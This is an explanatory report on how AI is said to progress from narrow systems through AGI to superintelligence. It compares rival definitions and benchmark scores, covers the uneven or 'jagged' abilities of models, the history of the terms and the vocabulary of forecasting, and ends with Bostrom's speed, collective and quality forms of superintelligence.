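# From narrow AI to superintelligence: the assumed transition and its use in long-term forecasts

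## Basic terms and the origin of the three-step picture

Many long-term forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it develops in three steps, from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. This report calls that assumed course the transition. Narrow AI is competent only at one task or a small set of related tasks. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but does nothing else. AGI matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which many writers shorten to ASI, far exceeds humans across virtually all domains.

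Narrow systems have existed for decades. People disagree about whether AGI is already here, and superintelligence remains a forecast.

### Generality and performance

The three labels depend on how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the first generality and the second performance. It measures performance against people who already have the skill. To rate a program's English writing, for instance, it would compare the program only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A program at the 50th percentile does as well as the middle person in that group, and a program at the top of the scale beats everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance.

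A narrow AI system can be very good at its task. The chess engine Stockfish has the highest possible performance and almost no generality. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is in the same category, since Morris and colleagues judge that it does this one job better than the world's top scientists.

A human adult is harder to place. Adults are plainly general, since they can hold a conversation, plan a journey, learn a card game and notice when they are confused. But the standard compares them with adults skilled at each task, so an accountant who has never programmed falls below the median programmer, as well as the median translator and chemist. Hardly anyone would reach the median of *skilled* adults on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues grant that individual people perform unevenly and count them as generally intelligent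 anyway. Still, calling a machine "human-level" can obscure the fact that a system meeting the 50th-percentile standard on most tasks would resemble a whole staff of competent people more than any one person.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text and can now also write software and operate a computer. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals on the lowest level of the general column. They found those models competent at short essays and simple code, but on most other tasks only about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better. That placement is long out of date. Wu (吴, 2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), collected the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6%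 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

These percentages come from different tests, so they aren't points on one scale. They still make it hard to place the model on the performance axis.

The generality axis also has problems. Morris and colleagues give it only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports their objection that generality is not a yes-or-no property. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master, though they expect the share to be very high but short of 100%. A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries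 to supply the list of tasks by starting from a taxonomy of human cognition. It argues that earlier tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the uneven profile of a system that is superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An older, related phrase is "jagged technological frontier", which Dell'Acqua and colleagues used in 2023 to describe the results of a field experiment with management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

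People use the word for two different things. Sometimes they mean unevenness between broad abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and scores AI systems on each. The team found great strengths alongside deep weaknesses. For example, the models could not keep learning, so they had to pick up the context afresh in every interaction. Fortune (2026) reported that the best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, scored 57% overall.

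The other kind of unevenness occurs within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident, wrong answer to a prompt that looks nearly the same. This kind is arguably worse for the user. Someone who knows that a model is bad at office administration can give it other work, but they can't avoid weak spots that are invisible from outside and don't show up in an average score.

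Humans are also uneven, but they can often notice a weakness and work around it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D and then works harder. It contrasts this with an AI model that failed several times while working on chess endgames. The model was a superhuman programmer and had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its proposed positions were valid, yet it did not change its approach. It seems to have lacked metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking.

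Researchers only partly understand why systems turn out jagged. The experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* used a small artificial task in which the researchers knew every intermediate step. The first layer of the task was to compute five sums from a board of records, and the second layer built on those sums. A network that learned the second layer also learned a patchy version of the first, which explained some of its mistakes. But the network still made some mistakes even when it had the sums exactly right.

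Part of the unevenness may come from outside the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Measured ability also depends on the reliability required. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

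This unevenness is a problem for the three-step picture, which describes a system by a single level of ability at each step. A jagged system might be far better than every human mathematician while still being a poor office manager. By the time its weakest skill reached human level, its strongest skills could be well past it, so the system would never have been simply "human-level".

### Where the picture came from

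The British mathematician Alan Turing described an early version of the goal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in the October 1950 issue of the journal *Mind*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game appealed to him partly because the interrogator can ask about almost any field of human endeavour. Near the end of the paper, he hoped that "machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" and considered two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, as one teaches a child. Turing didn't know which was right and recommended trying both. In hindsight, the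 two approaches look a lot like the narrow and general routes.

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of the idea of a machine that leaves people far behind. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), drafted in 1963 and revised in 1964, defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first such machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat the line.

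B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. On this view, human-level AI is a stage on the way to ultraintelligence, and forecasters still tend to treat it that way.

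The middle step, artificial general intelligence, got its present name much later. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to discuss "artificial intelligence" were already aiming at human-level machines, so they needed no extra adjective. Over the following decades, Huxiu recounts, people stretched the term to cover chess programs and spam filters. The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. Hardly anyone noticed his use of the term. His definition, as Morris and colleagues quote it, begins with "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and also requires that the systems can reason with general knowledge and stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

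A second group then arrived at the same phrase independently. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts how Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in "2002 or so" under the provisional title *Real AI*, which seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The dates are slightly uncertain. Morris and colleagues date the term's spread among computer scientists to 2001. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says Goertzel popularised the term in 2007.

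"Narrow AI" came into use as the opposite of "general" AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting it with "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked the term "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a poor description of a machine like Deep Blue, IBM's very strong chess computer. Philosophers had also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel had doubts about "general" too, because no real system will ever be totally general.

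The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the last step to a wide readership. Much of the book concerns what might happen after machines reach the human level, and how quickly. The vocabulary had developed out of order, since Good described the final stage more than thirty years before Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence".

### How forecasters talk

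In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will be reached. It is usually a probability distribution over many possible dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2100, with the remaining 25% on later or never. The median is 2040, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median is not necessarily the most likely year, and it does not show how wide the spread is. In surveys, "median" often also means the middle answer when all the respondents' answers are put in order.

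Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That puts his median estimate for its arrival no later than the end of 2000.

A conditional question asks the respondent to suppose that some event has happened, as in "If AGI arrives by 2040, how likely is superintelligence within five years after that?" A person who thinks AGI by 2040 is improbable can still answer it, and a high answer does not commit them to expecting either event. The probability of both events is the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, and superintelligence within five years a 60% chance if AGI does arrive by then, gives the whole sequence a 30% chance, which is half the figure a reader would get by treating the 60% as the overall forecast.

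Finally, a forecast needs a criterion, a rule for judging whether it has come true. Turing provided quite a good one. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People could dispute who counts as average, but they could run the test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. That prediction doesn't specify how well they would have to play office politics. The same problem arose in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both spoke of AGI as having arrived.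 AGI Society noted that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Today's general-purpose models fit none of the three labels neatly. GPT-6 Astra does too many kinds of work to be narrow, but it still fails too often in long, loosely specified jobs to be called AGI. Wu reports that the ARC Prize team, which ran the ARC-AGI-3 test, said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Astra is not a superintelligence either, because it would need the kind of lead it has in mathematics in virtually every other domain too.

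## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Whether GPT-6 Astra, or any later system, is AGI depends on which humans it must match, on which tasks, and on how many of those tasks. Researchers and companies set these criteria differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and attributes this partly to AI companies, which write many of the definitions and tend to build their own models' strengths into them.

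### Definitions in terms of work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...". It presumably compares these systems with the people who do the work now, and the tasks are whatever someone will pay for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or distinct tasks. An AI that could do every well-paid office job and nothing else might cover more than half of a country's wage bill but less than half of its working hours.

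OpenAI has also used the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, includes it in a list of rival definitions. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a cruder financial definition, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* rejects this kind of test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

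Surveys of experts usually ask about occupations instead. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would tie the questionnaire to one camp, and they found "human-level" too elusive, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines an HLMI as one that can carry out "most human professions at least as well ...".

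One expert replied that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is. The complaint was fair, because a typical human can't perform surgery, so the phrase only makes sense if it means a typical member of each profession. Müller and Bostrom later thought they perhaps should also have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

A later series of surveys kept the name HLMI but changed its definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, described the 2016 version of its wording as a refinement of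 Müller and Bostrom's definition. That understates the change, because "most professions" became "every task", "at least as well" became "better", and the machine must now also be cheaper. A machine that matched the average practitioner in nine professions out of ten would easily meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of the later one. A robot surgeon that outperformed every human surgeon at ten times the cost would also fail to meet the later definition.

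The two definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in their summary as machines outperforming humans at every task. Their chapter on definitions gives the Müller and Bostrom wording, and a later chapter applies that wording to results from the Grace survey, which asked respondents about a much more demanding standard. A reader who sees "HLMI" in a forecast therefore needs to check which survey's definition applies.

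Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In principle this is nearly the same event as their HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Respondents nevertheless answered the two questions very differently, and Grace and colleagues don't know why.

Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting team later adopted it. Sarma and colleagues summarize it as AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A TED-AI must match the best chemist in chemistry and the best litigator in litigation, a standard no single human has ever come close to meeting. The definition excludes physical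 work, which makes it easier to meet than Grace's HLMI in that respect.

### Definitions in terms of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper from Dan Hendrycks's team, counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, regardless of which jobs it can do. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built up over about a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The team adapted human tests for each of the theory's broad abilities and made each of the ten resulting domains worth up to 10 points. The total is the AGI score, and 100% counts as AGI.

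| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
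| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy text and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
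| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain breaks down further. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking things together (such as a face and a name), 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for remembering things exactly. GPT-5 got none of these 10 points. A person grades each system using the best tests available at the time, and the team accepts that graders may reach different scores.

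"A Definition of AGI" sets a higher bar than its phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than having a degree. Calculus is worth 2 points and keeping a beat is worth 1, so a historian who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat can score at most 97% and, strictly, doesn't meet the definition of general intelligence.

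The weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns it 9 points, as many as a 90% score on knowledge would. A slow system can still think, but Reynolds argues that one that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because adding up the domain scores implicitly assumes that great strength in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another.

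GPT-5's score depends a good deal on how the ten domain scores are combined. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the score would fall from 57% to 44%. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, it would be zero, because GPT-5 scored zero in one domain.

Hendrycks's team concedes much of this. The paper describes equal weighting as one reasonable scheme among many, warns that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The weights also have no effect on which systems pass, since 100% requires full marks in every domain. They matter to anyone who reads 57% as "a bit over halfway there" or sets the bar below 100%. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, do both. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored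 the Hendrycks paper, frames a forecast around a score of 95%, which a system could reach with only half marks for memory storage.

Psychologists developed the underlying theory without any verdict about AI in mind, which counts in its favour. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the people applying it to machines still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and treat memory. Giving machines human tests is also a problem because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, a machine with a good exam score can't necessarily do what a human with the same score could. Hendrycks's team tries to limit this problem by testing many separate abilities and recommending that graders rephrase questions, in case a model has trained on them.

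In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No 2026 model therefore has an official score, and the 57% figure is a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra. Khoja later added that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, dated March 2026, avoids the weighting problem by not computing a total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give an AI and a large sample of people the same broad set of private tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

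DeepMind's researchers would compare AI systems with a demographically representative group of adults who have at least finished secondary school, rather than with Hendrycks's ideal adult. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of that group in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in it. According to the paper, a system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with at least some real-world situations. The researchers don't name a percentile at which AGI begins. They published profiles of three imaginary systems but no scores for real ones, because good private tests don't yet exist for areas such as metacognition, attention and social cognition.

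Their framework therefore has a better human comparison than Hendrycks's but far fewer results. It also treats learning and memory as separate faculties, which usefully distinguishes a system that can't take in a new fact from one that takes it in but loses it a week later. The framework leaves speed off its list of faculties because speed depends partly on hardware, though the researchers still want testers to measure it.

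The AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the original ARC tests, defines AGI, in the version Toner quotes, as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". This definition depends on how much experience the system needs to become good at something unfamiliar, and the natural comparison is with a person meeting the same problem for the first time. A system could hold every professional qualification and still not meet the definition if it got them by studying millions of worked examples. The philosopher Raphaël Millière described a similar difference between people and AI for Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). An image model could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, but when Millière and others asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept producing the pelican on the bicycle. A seven-year-old girl drew the reversed picture immediately.

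The ARC tests are meant to measure this kind of ability, and scores on them have risen quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% only a few months later. The definition that had looked hardest for language models to meet may turn out to be one of the easier ones, at least as far as this test captures it.

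*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions differently, into those that count tasks, those that look for transfer of learning to new tasks, those that list capabilities, and those that propose one underlying mechanism of intelligence. It criticizes all four groups, and its objection to the task-counting definitions is that they "count outputs without counting costs". That is true of OpenAI's charter and of Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, but Grace and colleagues did count costs, which made their definition much harder to meet.

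### Two hard cases

The table shows whether two hypothetical AIs would count as AGI (or as HLMI, FAOL or TED-AI) under the definitions above. The first, the forgetful expert, does expert-level work in any session but starts the next one with no memory of the last. The second, the desk worker, keeps its memory between sessions and can do anything a skilled person can do at a computer, but can't lift, drive or cook.

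| Definition | Forgetful expert | Desk worker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Unclear |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Probably not | Depends on "most" |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | No | No |
| FAOL | No | No |
| TED-AI | Probably not | Yes, if it matches the best experts |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No, 90% at most | Yes, if it passes all ten domains |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | No, unless outside notes make up for it | Probably, apart from motor control |
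| Chollet's definition | Unclear | Depends on how it learned |

The forgetful expert does badly because most jobs last longer than a session. A lawyer, for example, needs to remember what a client said days earlier. If someone divided legal work into pieces that each fitted into one session, the forgetful expert could do every piece superbly, and it might satisfy OpenAI's charter if judged by the number of tasks it can do. But a person would have to divide the work and supply the background each time, which makes it hard to describe the system as "highly autonomous". It would also fall short of Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires it to practise whole professions, because it could not remember earlier conversations with clients as a typical lawyer does.

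It is less clear whether the forgetful expert would count as TED-AI. It could learn a new skill and use it until the session ended, but whether that satisfies "learning new skills" depends on whether learning has to last. Chollet's wording raises the same question, since a system might acquire skills very efficiently and then lose them all overnight. The forgetful expert's expertise alone does not show whether it meets Chollet's definition, because that expertise might come entirely from training data.

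Developers already give systems a substitute for memory by putting whole codebases into a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) or connecting the model to a database it can search. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions", in which one ability covers for the lack of another, and argues that long context windows are inefficient and won't work for tasks that build up over days or weeks. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, adds that once the window overflows, the information disappears. A home robot that lost information this way wouldn't know which plants it watered last week.

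DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, by whatever means. They would also test the system as a whole, with its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. A system with a poor memory but excellent tools for storing and finding records might therefore pass their memory tests, while Hendrycks's team would still see a gap in its memory. DeepMind's approach seems better for predicting what a system will do at work, where an employer has little reason to care whether it remembers a client's details or looks them up. Its drawback, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a test of historical memory becomes a test of web searching if the system can go online.

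Early tests for human-like AI often involved the physical world. One, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. But machines kept struggling with objects long after they had mastered calculation, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Mitchell recounts in *Scientific American* how common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world and came to mean the mastery of cognitive tasks, or of what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This change moved the standard towards what machines were good at. Hendrycks's team says it excludes physical abilities because it wants to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Defining AI Agents* reports that the Levels of AGI scheme counts physical abilities towards a system's generality but doesn't require them.

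Grace's HLMI and FAOL include physical work. The survey asked about truck drivers and surgeons, and about physically installing the wiring in a new home. An AI that can do only desk work therefore meets neither definition. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, which would be one explanation for the gap between the two answers. DeepMind's framework is a partial exception among the cognitive definitions because it lists control of a body or a robot as one part of the generation faculty, though most of the framework covers other abilities.

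Whether an AI that can do only desk work meets Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI depends on whether professions are counted by job title or by number of workers, an ambiguity they noticed afterwards. Many job titles are desk jobs, so the AI might qualify if every title counts equally. It could fail if professions are weighted by how many people do them, because drivers, farmers, builders, cooks and cleaners would then count for much more.

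### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they think general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and strong ability within them. They say it doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, because no individual human has all of these and we still consider humans generally intelligent.

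They sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, which they associate with the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that the leading language models had passed the lower two tiers, and that this is more than we require of people to consider them generally intelligent.

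They answer some obvious objections. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biases too. Language models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. A similar argument could be made for the forgetful expert. People with severe amnesia may be unable to hold down a job, but it would be odd to say they have no general intelligence.

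Some of the other definitions also look strange in light of this argument, because any individual adult would fall far short of TED-AI and Grace's HLMI. Those definitions may be right for predicting when machines could replace a workforce, but they don't describe the kind of intelligence a person has. *Pathways to AGI* reports a weaker argument that AGI has arrived, from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who pointed to Claude's ability to write code about as well as the company's best engineers. That ability is impressive depth in one field, but it isn't evidence of breadth.

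Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the San Diego group has weakened the term's meaning. They trace the original idea to work such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that high test scores don't establish this ability. Developers train models on the tests or on very similar material, and a chatbot once passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges.

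They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then sort photographs they had never seen. No one concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same classifications as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

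The news experiment is the stronger of these two arguments because it found a difference in behaviour. A system that can't tell when it is likely to be wrong will make worse decisions, whatever is happening inside it. The pigeon example is less persuasive because the birds' skill was extremely narrow, as giving them a different task would show. Some of the article's other evidence is out of date. It relies partly on 2023 studies of how few workplace tasks AI could automate, and it describes language models as struggling with long chains of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can now work alone for hours, but that time drops sharply when users need higher reliability, which supports the article's complaint about dependability.

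Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to the San Diego argument's reliance on functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a thing does and not on what it is made of. People who reject functionalism have no reason to accept that a machine thinks because it acts as if it does. This is a serious objection to a claim about minds, but it matters less for definitions based on work, since a machine that can do a lawyer's job will affect lawyers whether or not it understands the law.

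Toner thinks this dispute arises because the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. While AI was far from the cloud, the term was useful for indicating a general direction, and nobody needed to know exactly where the edges were. Today's systems are inside it. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a clear direction. The jaggedness of AI, meaning its uneven abilities, makes this worse. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a child to that of a graduate, it might have met every definition at about the same time. Instead, there could be long gaps between meeting one definition and meeting another.

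She suggests naming the specific milestone one cares about. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about jobs could talk about AI that is as adaptable as a human. A third milestone would be self-sufficient AI, which no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This is good advice for forecasters, but it doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because anyone who uses "as adaptable as a human" still has to specify which humans and which tasks.

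Others would rather repair the term. *Real AGI* proposes to reserve it for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", because people now apply "AGI" to everything from existing language models to superintelligence. That definition would at least exclude the forgetful expert, but it adds to an already long list of definitions, and nobody can make the rest of the field adopt it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a more modest proposal that people who claim a system is AGI be required to disclose the choices behind their test. Such a rule would have made Brockman's and Huang's statements of September 2026 much easier to assess.

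The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further than Toner. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, and she considers AGI little more than a very good marketing slogan. In her view, different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them bad at long-term planning, so no single kind of intelligence could be best at both.

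*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) supports her view with a mathematical result, the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. The paper also argues that humans aren't truly general, so copying them is a poor way to reach generality. It adds that Chollet acknowledges this limit, and that Legg and Hutter wrote about "universal intelligence" partly because they thought human intelligence was too limited a standard.

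The theorem proves less than it seems to, because it averages over all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. Real problems have a lot of structure, so one method can do well on many of them. Gopnik's example of the trade-off in children is harder to dismiss, but it concerns a single brain at a single age. An AI company can combine a model that learns quickly with another that plans well and sell the pair as one product.

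Psychologists also disagree about the evidence for general intelligence in humans. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a common underlying ability, the "g factor". Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, disputes that explanation, arguing that such tests capture what a culture currently values and teaches. Schoolchildren now learn calculus, which almost no one could learn a few centuries ago, but this doesn't make them cleverer than their ancestors.

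If Gopnik and Lupyan are right, it is a mistake to treat general intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of. Hendrycks's team comes close to that mistake when it likens overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine. But its score is a sum over ten lists of abilities, and it would work just as well if those abilities had nothing in common. HLMI and TED-AI don't depend on a common ability either, because a machine could do every job on a list, and replace the people who did those jobs, without having any one thing that deserves the name "general intelligence".

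## Definitions of superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence, like definitions of AGI, compare a machine with people. They also have to specify by how much the machine must outperform people, and whether it must outperform an average adult, the best specialist in each field, or an institution full of specialists.

The usual starting point is still Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess engine, but it doesn't specify how much "greatly" is. It also has a small technical problem, because in some domains nothing can do much better than a competent human. For example, a superintelligence can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, since perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* avoids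 this problem by requiring a machine to be either far better than every human or optimal in each cognitive domain.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom (2014), in the chapter *Forms of Superintelligence*, describes three ways in which a mind could be superintelligent.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The physical world would seem almost frozen to it. A teacup takes just under half a second to fall a metre, but to such a mind the fall would seem to last more than an hour.

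Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Current cognitive systems include companies, academic fields and humanity as a whole, and Bostrom thinks a 50% rise in world population would fall far short of this standard. His example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

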